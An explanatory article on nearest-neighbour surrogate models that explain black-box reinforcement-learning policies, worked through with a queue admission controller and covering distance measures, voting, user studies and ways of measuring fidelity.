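# Nearest-neighbour surrogate models of black-box reinforcement-learning policies: how they explain, and how faithful they can be

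## What is a surrogate model of a black-box policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent can meet. The policy is now usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why it picks one action over another.

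A surrogate model is a common way to study a black-box policy. An analyst records situations and the actions the policy chose in them, fits a much simpler model to these pairs, and studies that model in place of the network. For a new situation, a nearest-neighbour surrogate returns the action the policy took in the most similar recorded situations.

### A queue controller as an example

Jobs arrive at a server, wait in line and leave once served. As each job arrives, a controller decides whether to admit or reject it. Pokou (2026) uses this problem as a benchmark in *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, and the numbers below are from that paper.

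The state is all the information available to the controller when it chooses an action. Here it is two numbers, the queue length, from 0 to 30, and the arrival regime, an index from 0 to 20 of how heavily jobs are arriving. There are therefore 31 × 21 = 651 possible states. The two actions are admit and reject. Admitting a job earns a reward of 2.0, and the penalties are 0.40 for rejecting a job, 0.10 for holding jobs in the queue, and 4.0 for overflow.

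If only the next reward counted, the controller would admit everybody. But each admission lengthens the queue and raises later costs, so the agent has to maximise a sum of rewards over time, called the return. The return weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With Pokou's value of 0.95, a reward one step away counts for 95% of its size and one fourteen steps away for slightly less than half.

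Arrivals are random, so the same policy can produce different returns from the same starting point. The value function gives the average. For a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s$ it is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps ahead when the controller starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the random arrivals. A close relative, the action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, gives the expected return if the controller first takes action $a$ and only then follows $\pi$. An optimal policy picks, in every state, the action with the highest optimal action value. The textbook name for the whole package of states, actions, rewards, discount factor and transition probabilities is a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present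 state and action and not on anything earlier.

A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state, written $\pi(s) = a$. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. For example, it might admit a job with probability 0.9 and reject it with probability 0.1. Most work on surrogates with a finite set of actions assumes a deterministic policy, because each state then has exactly one chosen action.

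With 651 states and known probabilities, Pokou could calculate the optimal policy exactly. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when this isn't possible. *Empirical Evaluation of Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Service Control* (2026) identifies the two usual obstacles for queues as unknown system parameters and dynamics too complicated to analyse. From here on, we assume that the arrival probabilities are unknown and that a neural network has learned to run the queue from experience.

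### Black-box access and its two forms

The first reinforcement-learning programs kept their values in a table. For the queue, the table would have 1,302 entries, one for each state and action, which is few enough for a person to read. Tables grow very quickly with finer resolution, however, so later programs used neural networks, which are harder to read. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) explains that a single weight is informative only in relation to the weights of all the other layers, and that two networks with different weights can behave much alike. Inspecting the weights is therefore of limited help, and it is often impossible, for instance when a vendor supplies the controller as a sealed product.

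Methods that treat the policy as a black box use only states and actions, which the analyst can collect in two ways. Under query access, the analyst chooses a state, feeds it to the policy and records the action. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) require only this access in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. Under observation, the analyst watches the policy at work and cannot choose which states come up. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) adopt this position, which they call that of a "passive spectator", in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*.

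The difference matters because a competent policy avoids large parts of the state space. A good queue controller starts rejecting jobs well before the line is full, so a log of thousands of episodes may not contain one state with 28 jobs waiting. A surrogate built from that log can only extrapolate to 28 jobs. With query access, the analyst can give the policy that state and observe which action it returns.

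Bewley and colleagues fitted decision trees to the driving of two hand-written controllers in a traffic simulator with five track layouts. Trees fitted only to data from the largest layout worked well on the other tracks, but those fitted only to data from the smallest did poorly elsewhere, probably because the small track produced too little variety in the vehicles' positions relative to one another. Bastani and colleagues used an algorithm that queried the policy on new inputs generated for each branch of the tree, and compared it with CART, a standard tree-fitting method that used only the given data. In the mountain-car control problem the gain was small: the tree matched 81.3% of the policy's test actions, against 78.6% for CART. In the pendulum problem, where actions are continuous, the mean squared error was 0.56, against 1.66 for CART.

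The same contrast appears more formally in the theory of imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) separates a learner that receives a fixed set of expert episodes from an active one that asks the expert for actions while it moves through the environment itself. The active learner can always do at least as well, because it can follow the expert's advice at each step and so reproduce the fixed data. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) shows that it can also do much better, with a gap in the number of samples that can be exponential in the length of an episode. These results are about learners that have to perform well rather than explain a policy, but part of the mechanism is relevant to both. A copy that makes one mistake may reach a state the records do not cover, where it has no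 data to guide its next action.

With query access, it can be hard to choose which states to query. Any pair of queue length and arrival regime makes sense, but most arbitrary combinations of pixel values in a camera image or joint angles in a robot never occur, and the policy's output on them may have little to do with its behaviour in use.

### Action regions and decision boundaries

Whichever way the data arrive, a surrogate has to reproduce a map of the state space. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, gives the map a formal description. The action region of an action $a$ is the set of states in which the policy chooses it,

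$$\mathcal{R}_a = \{ s : \pi(s) = a \},$$

and the decision boundary between two actions is the set of states where their regions touch. On a grid like that of the queue, where states are whole numbers, the boundary consists of the pairs of adjacent states with different actions. Pokou states the definitions for optimal policies, but they apply to any deterministic policy, including a bad one.

The queue controller's decisions can be drawn on a map with queue length on the horizontal axis and arrival regime on the vertical axis. Suppose, for illustration, that the network admits a job whenever the queue length plus 0.7 times the arrival regime is at most 24. The limit, meaning the longest queue at which it still admits a job, is then 24 in the quietest regime, 17 in regime 10 and 10 in regime 20. With 15 jobs waiting, the controller admits the next one in regime 5 and rejects it in regime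 18. On the map, a single boundary that leans left as it rises separates the admit region on the left from the reject region on the right. The limits for the 21 regimes are enough to reproduce all 651 decisions.

Real policies can be this simple. Operations researchers have known for decades that, under suitable conditions, the optimal action changes only once as a state variable grows, which gives a threshold in one dimension and a switching curve in two. In the four queue and seven inventory problems that Pokou solved exactly, the optimal policies formed a few connected regions with fairly simple boundaries. But those are optimal policies for small, well-structured problems, and a trained network's policy may not be as regular. Patchy training might leave it with an isolated group of states in the middle of the admit region where it rejects, and an explanation should reveal them.

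A black-box query returns only a label, "admit" or "reject", without showing how close the decision was. The analyst therefore has to infer the boundary from where the labels change. If the network admits at 17 jobs in regime 10 and rejects at 18, the boundary lies between the two.

### What a surrogate is for

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, defines a surrogate as a model that a person can reason with directly instead of querying the original. Fitting one means trading closeness to the original against simplicity. Most surrogates have to agree with the original only on a finite set of points. A stricter class has to give the same output everywhere in the domain, and some surrogates fall in between, such as those that have to give the same output only on plausible inputs. For the queue, an analyst could check all 651 states one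 by one. With a few continuous state variables that is impossible, and the analyst can usually check agreement only on a sample.

A global surrogate covers the whole policy, such as the complete map of the queue controller. A local surrogate explains one decision. For example, the controller rejected a job when 18 others were waiting in regime 10. A simple model fitted to nearby states would show that the controller would have admitted the job with one fewer in the queue, or in regime 8 instead of 10.

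Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, found that methods define "nearby" very differently. LIME, the best known, draws random points around the case in question and gives closer ones more weight. Another method first finds the closest point with the opposite outcome and samples around that. As a result, methods with the same stated aim can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, raise the more basic objection that explanations of one state at a time do not let a supervisor judge the agent's overall competence or predict what it will do next.

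Nearest-neighbour surrogates do not fit neatly on either side of this division. The stored states cover the whole policy, but a user normally sees them one lookup at a time. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method, which splits the state space into cells around reference points. They say that a fuller global explanation would need a description of each cell that makes sense without the others.

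Surrogates also differ from interpretable policies that are meant to control the system themselves. The designer trains such a policy to be readable from the start, often with some loss of performance, and it has no original to match. A surrogate has to match the network, which stays in control. The literature does not always separate these aims, because many papers judge surrogates by the return they achieve when they run the system themselves. Deproost and colleagues report that their simplified policies equal or slightly outperform the network they came from. This is good news for somebody who wants a readable controller, but a surrogate that truly achieves a higher return than the policy must be choosing different actions somewhere, which makes the result mixed for somebody who wants an explanation. *ORCAID* (2026), a method that extracts rules, more usefully reports the reward relative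 to the original policy separately from the error in reproducing its actions.

Nearest-neighbour surrogates are a minority. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers papers up to 2024, lists 34 surrogate works, of which 17 use decision trees. It has no heading for nearest neighbours. The closest entry is a rule-based method by Soares and colleagues that assigns an action to every state similar to a prototype. Trees and rules divide the state space by explicit conditions ("more than 17 jobs waiting"), and linear models give each state variable a weight, whereas a nearest-neighbour surrogate stores examples and a distance measure.

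### The user reads the surrogate

All these forms share one weakness, which Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) state in an earlier survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*: "the explanation is still the approximated model, not the original policy". If the surrogate of the queue controller places the limit in regime 10 at 15 jobs when the network's limit is 17, the user will wrongly believe that the system turns jobs away at 16, and nothing in the surrogate would reveal the mistake.

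The mismatch between a surrogate and its policy can be sizeable. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) fitted decision trees as surrogates to explain agents that play Atari games. In *Breakout*, the tree predicted 92.3% of the agent's actions, so for about one decision in thirteen it would explain an action the agent did not take. When the researchers made the games less predictable by randomly repeating the previous action, the figure fell to 85.6% for *Breakout* and 73.9% for *Star Gunner*.

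Matching outputs are evidence about what the policy does, but different computations can produce the same outputs. Bastani and colleagues' claim that a good enough surrogate mirrors the computation of the original model therefore seems too strong. Equally accurate surrogates can even differ in which variables they indicate are important, as *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns.

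But a surrogate that matches the policy poorly gives little basis for explaining it, so the first thing to check is how often the two agree. This is usually called fidelity, and *ReShap* (2026), for example, reports it as the percentage of states in which the two choose the same action. The percentage depends on which states are counted and how often. The surrogate with the misplaced limit in regime 10 is wrong in only two states, at 16 and 17 jobs, and if it is right everywhere else, it agrees with the network in 99.7% of the 651 states. If the queue spends half its time in those two states, however, the surrogate is wrong half the time.

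## How does a nearest-neighbour surrogate reproduce and explain a decision?

A nearest-neighbour surrogate stores a policy's recorded decisions unchanged and looks up the relevant ones for each query. In statistics, the idea goes back to 1951, when Fix and Hodges proposed it for classifying new observations. Cover and Hart published the classic analysis of its errors in 1967. Case-based reasoning, a parallel tradition in artificial intelligence, solves a new problem by finding similar old ones and reusing their solutions. Its researchers have long argued that the old cases also explain the answer.

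### The rule, step by step

The analyst first collects pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, where $s_i$ is a state and $a_i$ is the action the black-box policy chose there. The analyst then chooses a distance $d(s, s')$, a number that is small when two states should count as similar. The usual starting point is the Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two states treated as points. For a new state $s$, the program calculates the distance to every stored state and keeps the $k$ closest, the set $N_k(s)$. The surrogate then chooses an action by a vote among these neighbours.

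In the simplest version, each neighbour has one vote. Pokou instead gives closer neighbours more weight, in proportion to the inverse of their distance:

$$\hat{\pi}_k(s) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s_i \in N_k(s)} w_i(s)\, \mathbf{1}\{a_i = a\}, \qquad w_i(s) = \frac{1/d(s,s_i)}{\sum_{s_j \in N_k(s)} 1/d(s,s_j)}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{a_i = a\}$ equals 1 if the policy chose action $a$ at that neighbour and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total weight of the neighbours where the policy chose $a$. The surrogate returns the action with the largest total. Because the weights add up to 1, each total is also that action's share of the vote. Pokou fitted this rule to optimal actions rather than to a network's choices, but the calculation is the same.

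Ties need a fixed rule, such as always choosing to reject. A stored state identical to the new one also needs a rule, because its distance is zero and its inverse-distance weight would be infinite. An exact match is usually given all the weight. Exact matches are common in small problems. For example, Pokou's largest training samples have 6,400 pairs for a queue with only 651 states.

If an action is a number, such as a steering angle, the surrogate returns the weighted average of the neighbours' actions, $\sum_i w_i(s)\, a_i$. This can fail near a decision boundary. If the policy steers left around an obstacle in one stored state and right around it in another, the average action steers straight into the obstacle.

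Averaging also introduces a bias when the neighbours all lie on one side of the new state. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) corrects for this in agents that learn from an expert's records. A neural network adapts each neighbour's action to the difference between that neighbour's state and the new one, and the program averages the adapted actions. This correction is of doubtful value for an explanation, because the adapted actions do not appear in the records and the user has to trust a second network.

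### A worked example

Take the queue again, this time with a stricter controller than the one in the earlier illustration. An analyst wants to know what it does with 6 jobs waiting in arrival regime 3, or (6, 3) for short. These are the three closest stored states:

| Stored state | Action | Distance from (6, 3) | Inverse distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | admit | 1 | 1 |
| (7, 4) | reject | 1.41 | 0.71 |
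| (6, 5) | reject | 2 | 0.5 |

With $k = 1$, the surrogate uses only (5, 3) and predicts admit. With $k = 3$, the two rejections have a combined weight of 1.21 against 1 for the admission, so it predicts reject, with 55% of the vote.

The records are not enough to determine which answer is right, because at least two controllers would have produced all three stored actions. One admits whenever queue length plus arrival regime is at most 9, so it admits at (6, 3). The other uses a limit of 8, so it rejects there.

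With $k = 1$, the surrogate divides the map into Voronoi cells. Each cell surrounds one stored state and contains every point that is closer to it than to any other stored state, and the surrogate returns the same action throughout the cell. The walls between cells are straight lines halfway between stored states. If $q$ is the queue length and $\lambda$ the arrival regime, the cell around (5, 3) contains the states where

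$$2q + \lambda < 15.5 \quad \text{and} \quad q + 2\lambda < 13.5.$$

The surrogate admits inside this cell and rejects outside it, so these two walls are its whole decision boundary. The wall between the two reject cells does not affect any decision.

With only three records, the cells are very large and some of the surrogate's decisions are unreasonable. When the queue is empty in regime 7, the closest stored state is (6, 5), at a distance of 6.3, so the surrogate rejects a job even though none are waiting. More records would shrink the cells and usually bring the surrogate's boundary closer to the policy's. With larger $k$, the map still splits into cells, but the states in each cell share the same $k$ neighbours, and the weighted vote can make the boundary curve.

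The distance in this example arbitrarily treats one job in the queue as equal to one step of the arrival regime. If the operator recorded arrivals in units ten times smaller, regime 3 would become 30 and the three distances would become 1, 10.05 and 20. The surrogate with $k = 3$ would then admit the job with about 87% of the vote, even though the controller had not changed.

With $k = 1$ the answer at (6, 3) is still admit, but the rest of the map changes greatly. The surrogate now admits every job in regimes 0 to 3, even with 30 waiting, and rejects every job from regime 4 upwards, even with an empty queue. A reader would conclude from this map that the controller ignores the queue. The value of $k$ and the scale of the variables are therefore part of the explanation, and the analyst should report both with every answer.

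### Choosing a distance

The usual remedy for arbitrary units is to standardise each variable, which means dividing it by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. This cancels the units, but the standard deviation depends on which states the analyst happened to collect.

If all 651 states are equally common, the standard deviation is 8.9 for queue length and 6.1 for arrival regime. Now imagine a log of the controller at work, in which it kept the queue within a narrow band, and suppose the standard deviations there are 2 and 6. One job then counts for as much as three steps of the regime. The same three records give these answers at (6, 3):

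| Scale of the variables | Closest record | Answer, $k = 1$ | Answer, $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | (5, 3) | admit | reject (55%) |
| Arrivals in units ten times smaller | (5, 3) | admit | admit (87%) |
| Standardised, all states equally common | (5, 3) | admit | admit (53%) |
| Standardised, log with a steady queue | (6, 5) | reject | reject (71%) |

A variable that the policy holds steady gets more weight in the distance measure. This may be desirable, since small changes in such a variable can matter a lot, but here it is a side effect of how the analyst gathered the data.

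Standardising isn't enough for camera images, because two frames of the same road can differ in thousands of pixels when the car has moved slightly. Researchers therefore pass each state through an encoder, a neural network $\varphi$ that turns the image into a shorter list of numbers called an embedding, and measure the distance between embeddings: $d(s, s') = \lVert \varphi(s) - \varphi(s') \rVert$.

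*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) takes its encoder from the policy itself. The encoder is the policy network without its final layer, and it typically represents a state by about 100 numbers. Distances between states then reflect the differences that the network has learned to detect. The method requires access to the network's internals, so it cannot be used on a true black box.

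*ProtoX* (Ragodos and Lin, 2022) trains a separate encoder from recorded states and actions alone. The encoder learns to treat two states as similar if they occur close together in time and the agent took the same action in both. This needs no access to the agent, but it makes the resulting precedents partly circular. If training has already pulled together states with the same action, it is less impressive that the nearest stored state agrees with the decision. Similarity is also harder for users to check, because they can see that 5 jobs is close to 6 but not why an encoder places two frames close together.

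Distance is harder to measure when states mix numbers with categories. Suppose the queue's state also includes the server's mode, which is normal, power-saving or maintenance. Coding these as 1, 2 and 3 would arbitrarily put maintenance twice as far from normal as power-saving is. A common alternative, Gower's distance, divides each numerical difference by the variable's range, counts a category as 0 if it matches and 1 if it doesn't, and averages the results.

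For the queue, a change of mode then counts as much as the difference between an empty line and 30 waiting jobs. With plenty of records, the surrogate would almost never use a precedent from another mode. That is sensible if the controller behaves differently in each mode, but otherwise it wastes relevant records. The analyst usually has to find out which is the case by trying several distance measures and checking which best predicts decisions kept out of the stored set.

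### Choosing k, and policies that act at random

In ordinary classification, a larger $k$ averages out mislabelled examples, but the records of a deterministic policy contain none. The surrogate already reproduces every record exactly with $k = 1$, so the only reason to use a larger $k$ is that voting may give a better boundary between the records.

The drawback of a larger $k$ is that the surrogate loses small features of the policy. Suppose the network rejects at one isolated recorded state deep inside the admit region. With $k = 1$, the surrogate rejects throughout the cell around that state. With $k = 5$, the admitting neighbours outvote it everywhere except at the state itself or very close to it, so the user is less likely to notice the isolated rejection.

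Stochastic policies require a larger $k$. Suppose the controller admits with probability 0.6 throughout some part of the map. The records there have randomly mixed labels, so a surrogate with $k = 1$ returns the more likely action only 60% of the time. If each neighbour has one vote, a majority of 25 neighbours gives the more likely action about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

The share of the vote also estimates the policy's probability of choosing an action, with a typical error of about ten percentage points for $k = 25$ and five for $k = 100$. But a larger $k$ includes more distant neighbours, where the policy's probabilities may be different. As the number of records grows, $k$ should therefore grow more slowly, so that the neighbours still move closer to the new state. The surrogate also can't use the convention for exact matches, because it would present a single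 random draw as the policy's answer.

A 60–40 vote is then ambiguous, because the policy may be choosing at random or may be deterministic with a decision boundary running between the neighbours. An analyst with query access can find out by querying the same state many times, but one who can only observe the policy has to wait for the state to come up again.

### What the user receives

For (6, 3) with $k = 3$, the user sees the answer (reject), the three stored states and the action taken in each. These precedents record what the policy did, which is an advantage over other surrogates such as decision trees, whose branches can misdescribe the policy. Even if the surrogate's answer at (6, 3) is wrong, the controller did admit a job at (5, 3).

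The split of the vote shows how much the neighbours disagree, and 55–45 suggests that a boundary is close, but the split doesn't measure confidence. For a state with 28 jobs waiting in regime 10, the same three records give 68% for reject, a clearer majority than at (6, 3), even though the closest record is 21.8 away. At that range the three distances are nearly equal, so the vote reflects only that two of the three records are rejections.

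The user also needs the distance to the nearest precedent, because even the nearest one may not be similar to the current state at all. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that looks up the nearest states in an expert's records and discards any beyond a fixed distance. A surrogate could do the same and return no answer when no states remain.

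In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) train interpretable controllers that choose actions by closeness to a few stored states. The weight of a stored state falls exponentially with its squared distance from the current state, while a default action always has a weight of one before normalisation. When the current state is far from every stored state, the default action gets almost all the normalised weight. The combined share of the stored states drops towards zero, which warns that the current state is unfamiliar. With the inverse-distance weights above, that combined share is always 100%, however remote the state.

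The user can also ask for a contrast, meaning the closest stored state in which the policy chose a different action. If the answer at (6, 3) is reject, the contrast is (5, 3), where the queue was one job shorter and the controller admitted a job. The contrast gives only an upper limit on how much the state would have to change for the policy to act differently, since the analyst may not have recorded the closest state where it does.

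*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) avoids this limitation by searching the policy itself. For states made up of discrete variables, its algorithm finds the connected region around a state in which the action stays the same, and the smallest changes to the state that lead to a different action. The search is exact and needs no surrogate. An analyst who can query the policy and wants only a contrast for one decision has little reason to take it from stored records.

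The user does not receive a reason for the decision. The record at (7, 4) differs from the query in both queue length and arrival regime, and nothing in it shows which of them led to the rejection. A decision tree would at least give the user a condition to test, such as "more than 5 jobs waiting".

The precedents did not cause the decision, since the network did not retrieve them to make it. The most similar experience may not even be the one that shaped the policy. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, re-examined a method that traces a decision to groups of training episodes by retraining the agent without each group. They found partial support for the claim that episodes far from a state can influence the decision there.

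The surrogate also lacks a summary of the whole policy, since each lookup covers a single state. The analyst can draw the cells as a map when there are two state variables, but not when there are ten.

### How well people use examples

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) showed 147 people recruited online a set of states with the agent's actions, and asked each person to predict its action in nine new states.

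In one task, the agent prescribed drugs to a simulated HIV patient. Participants saw six blood measurements as a bar graph and chose between four treatments, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. When asked how they had decided, 78% described comparing the new patient with the examples, and only one person described reasoning from the aim of the treatment. Participants were right 45% of the time when the researchers had picked examples to suit reasoning by similarity, and 33% when they had picked examples to reveal the agent's goal.

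Most people in this task therefore reasoned much like a nearest-neighbour surrogate, but less accurately. A program that predicted actions by similarity from the same 12 examples got 67% of the test states right. Part of the gap may come from the choice of distance measure, since some participants compared the heights of the bars and others compared the overall shape of the graph.

The results were very different in the other task, where the agent moved across a grid of coloured tiles. The 27% of participants who worked out a goal for the agent, such as reaching a blue square, predicted 66% of its moves. The 15% who compared examples predicted 27%, when guessing would have given 20%. These groups had only 20 and 11 people, who chose their own strategies, so some of the gap may be due to differences in ability. Even so, it suggests that precedents are a poor way to explain behaviour that is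 easier to understand as pursuing a goal.

*RACCER* (2023) tested contrasts, which show how a state would have to differ for the agent to act otherwise. Participants saw ten states for each agent, with contrasts from either RACCER or another method, GANterfactual-RL. Those who saw RACCER's contrasts then predicted the agents' actions with 76.19% accuracy. Because both groups saw contrasts, the experiment doesn't show whether contrasts work better than plain precedents.

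A supervisor may care more about noticing when an agent is about to fail than about predicting its every action. Vamshi and Yang showed 25 people a few example images of a racing-car agent's typical decisions, and told another 25 only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Both groups then rated how safely it would drive in 20 scenes. Their ratings were similar for the ten familiar scenes. The other ten had new road types and obstacles, and the agent failed in them. The group that had seen examples rated its safety more accurately in these scenes, while the other group tended to overestimate it.

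This may be because the new scenes looked unlike any of the examples, which would make it a visual version of the distance warning, but the experiment did not test that. The paper reports the difference without a significance test, and the mention of millions of simulations may itself have made the control group too confident. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) also reports that examples helped users judge when to trust an agent, and it compared them with standard explanation methods as well as with no explanation.

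Evidence from outside reinforcement learning is less favourable to examples. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations by example with explanations by rule in a system that advises people with diabetes. Rules slightly improved users' understanding of the system, as one would expect if users miss having a stated reason.

In an experiment by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson on case-based reasoning systems, participants responded well to past cases as explanations, and information that helped them compare the cases had some benefit. For the queue controller, this information could be a short note next to the precedent at (5, 3), such as "one job fewer, same arrival regime".

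## How is fidelity measured, and on which states?

Researchers have several ways to measure how well a surrogate reproduces its policy, and these can rank the same surrogates in opposite orders.

### Three measures

When there is a finite set of actions, the simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of states in which the surrogate $\hat{\pi}$ and the policy $\pi$ choose different actions:

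$$D_d = \Pr_{s \sim d}\left[\hat{\pi}(s) \neq \pi(s)\right].$$

The subscript $d$ stands for the state distribution, which sets how much each state counts. The fidelity percentages in most papers are $1 - D_d$.

When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, two models almost never agree exactly, so researchers usually report the mean squared error, the average of $(\hat{\pi}(s) - \pi(s))^2$ over the same distribution. This error depends on the units of the action, so *ORCAID* rescales it by each task's range of outputs before comparing nine control tasks.

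The value gap compares the returns of the policy and its surrogate instead of their actions. It is $J(\pi) - J(\hat{\pi})$, where $J$ is a policy's expected return, averaged over starting states. To measure it, the analyst has to let the surrogate control the system or a simulation of it.

As an illustration, suppose a car drives for 100 steps and earns 1 for each step it stays on the road. The road is wide except for a narrow bridge at step 51, where a steering error of 1° sends the car over the edge and ends the episode. Anywhere else the car recovers from its errors. Here are three surrogates, with their errors measured on the 100 states of the policy's own drive:

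| How the surrogate differs from the policy | Disagreement rate | Mean squared error | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° too far left, on the bridge only | 1% | 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.1° too far left in every state | 100% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 30° too far left once, in an empty car park at the start | 1% | 9 | 0 |

The first surrogate does well on both action comparisons but loses half the return. The second never matches the policy exactly but drives just as well. The third has by far the largest squared error because of a single harmless swerve.

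A low disagreement rate can also be trivial. In two of the Atari games in *ReShap*, one of the trained agents took the same action throughout, so every surrogate fitted to it matched it perfectly. A milder form of the problem arises whenever one action is rare. If the queue controller admits 95% of jobs, a surrogate that always admits has a disagreement rate of only 5%, even though it is wrong about every job the controller turns away.

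Measuring the match rate for each action separately can reveal poor predictions of rarer actions that the overall rate hides. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) described agents' behaviour in terms such as "speed is low" and turned the descriptions into rules in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. In the mountain-car problem, rules with two levels per variable matched 87.9% of the agent's actions, but the average of the match rates for each action was only 62.7%. With five levels, both figures were 91.6%. The overall rate rose by only 3.7 percentage points, although the rules had become much better at predicting the rarer actions.

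If a policy is stochastic, the analyst should compare its action probabilities with the surrogate's, for example by how much they differ on average. Sampled actions can differ even if the surrogate is perfect. If a controller admits with probability 0.6, two independent draws from it in the same state differ 48% of the time.

### Whose states count

In the first illustration of the queue controller, the controller admits a job in regime 10 when up to 17 others are waiting. Suppose a surrogate wrongly admits every job in regime 10 but is right in all other regimes, and the regime stays at 10 for a long time, with jobs arriving and leaving at equal rates.

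The same surrogate can have very different disagreement rates depending on which states are counted. Under the real controller, the queue ranges from 0 to 18 jobs and spends equal time at each length. The surrogate is wrong only at 18, so it disagrees in 1 decision out of 19, or 5.3%. If the surrogate ran the queue itself, the queue would reach 30 jobs, and the surrogate would be wrong at the 13 lengths from 18 upwards, or in 41.9% of its decisions. Counting all 651 states equally, as Pokou does when reporting policy error, gives a disagreement rate of 2.0%.

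Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, distinguishes fidelity on the states the black box visits from fidelity on the states the surrogate visits. Bewley's default for a surrogate that explains the black box is the states the black box visits, because the decisions it makes there are the ones that need explaining. Fidelity doesn't matter for a controller that will replace the black box.

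Bewley also allows a third choice, a set of states that the analyst picks because they are of interest. For example, an operator of the queue may want to know what the controller would do with 28 jobs waiting after a server fault. Such states hardly affect either average, so the analyst has to query them deliberately and report the result separately.

Whatever distribution the states come from, the surrogate's and the policy's actions must be compared in the same state. Bewley criticises a study of a car-following controller that ran the two separately and compared their actions at the same moments. After the first difference, the two cars are in different positions, so their actions may differ even if the surrogate and the policy would choose the same action in the same state, or be similar even if they would not.

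### How small errors compound

The surrogate and the policy move through the same states until they first disagree. If the surrogate disagrees with probability 1% at each step, independently of the other steps, it matches the policy for an entire 200-step episode with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. To match 95% of such episodes, it would need a per-step disagreement rate of about 0.026%.

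Real errors tend to cluster, although it is convenient to assume they are independent. With a 1% disagreement rate and 200-step episodes, the surrogate disagrees with the policy twice per episode on average. It could match no episode completely, if each contains exactly two disagreements, or 99 episodes out of 100, if all the disagreements fall in the remaining one.

The first disagreement often makes a second more likely, because it may take the surrogate to states the records don't cover. In the queue example, the surrogate wrongly admits a job when there are 18, which leads to 19 jobs, where it is wrong again.

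Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, bound how much worse a copy can perform than the expert it imitates. Suppose each of $T$ steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy disagrees with the expert at a rate $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states. The copy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first error, and the other from the number of steps that error can affect. For 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 1%, the bound is 400, which is more than the maximum possible penalty of 200 for an episode.

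If $\varepsilon$ is instead the disagreement rate on the copy's own states, the bound becomes $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small. With $u = 5$, the same 200 steps and 1% disagreement rate give an extra cost of at most 10. When a single error is fatal, as on the bridge, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which removes the advantage.

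Errors do not compound while the network stays in control and the surrogate only explains its decisions. The surrogate's errors do not affect which state comes next, so a disagreement rate of 1% on the network's states remains 1%. Compounding matters when a user follows the surrogate through many steps to predict a whole episode, or when a researcher judges the surrogate by its return.

### Collecting labels on the surrogate's own states

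The standard remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It works as follows:

1. Run the original policy, record its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Let the surrogate run the system and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the original policy for its action in each of these states.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, fit the surrogate again, and return to step 2.
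5. After a set number of rounds, keep the surrogate that does best on validation data.

Refitting a nearest-neighbour surrogate just means storing the new pairs. In the queue example, the surrogate would reach queues of 19 or more jobs in the first round, the controller would output "reject" for those states, and storing these pairs would largely correct the error.

Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one surrogate's error on the states it visits is close to the lowest error its type of model can achieve on all the collected data. The proof covers models fitted by minimising a well-behaved convex loss. Nearest-neighbour voting isn't fitted this way, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly, but the reason for collecting the extra labels still applies.

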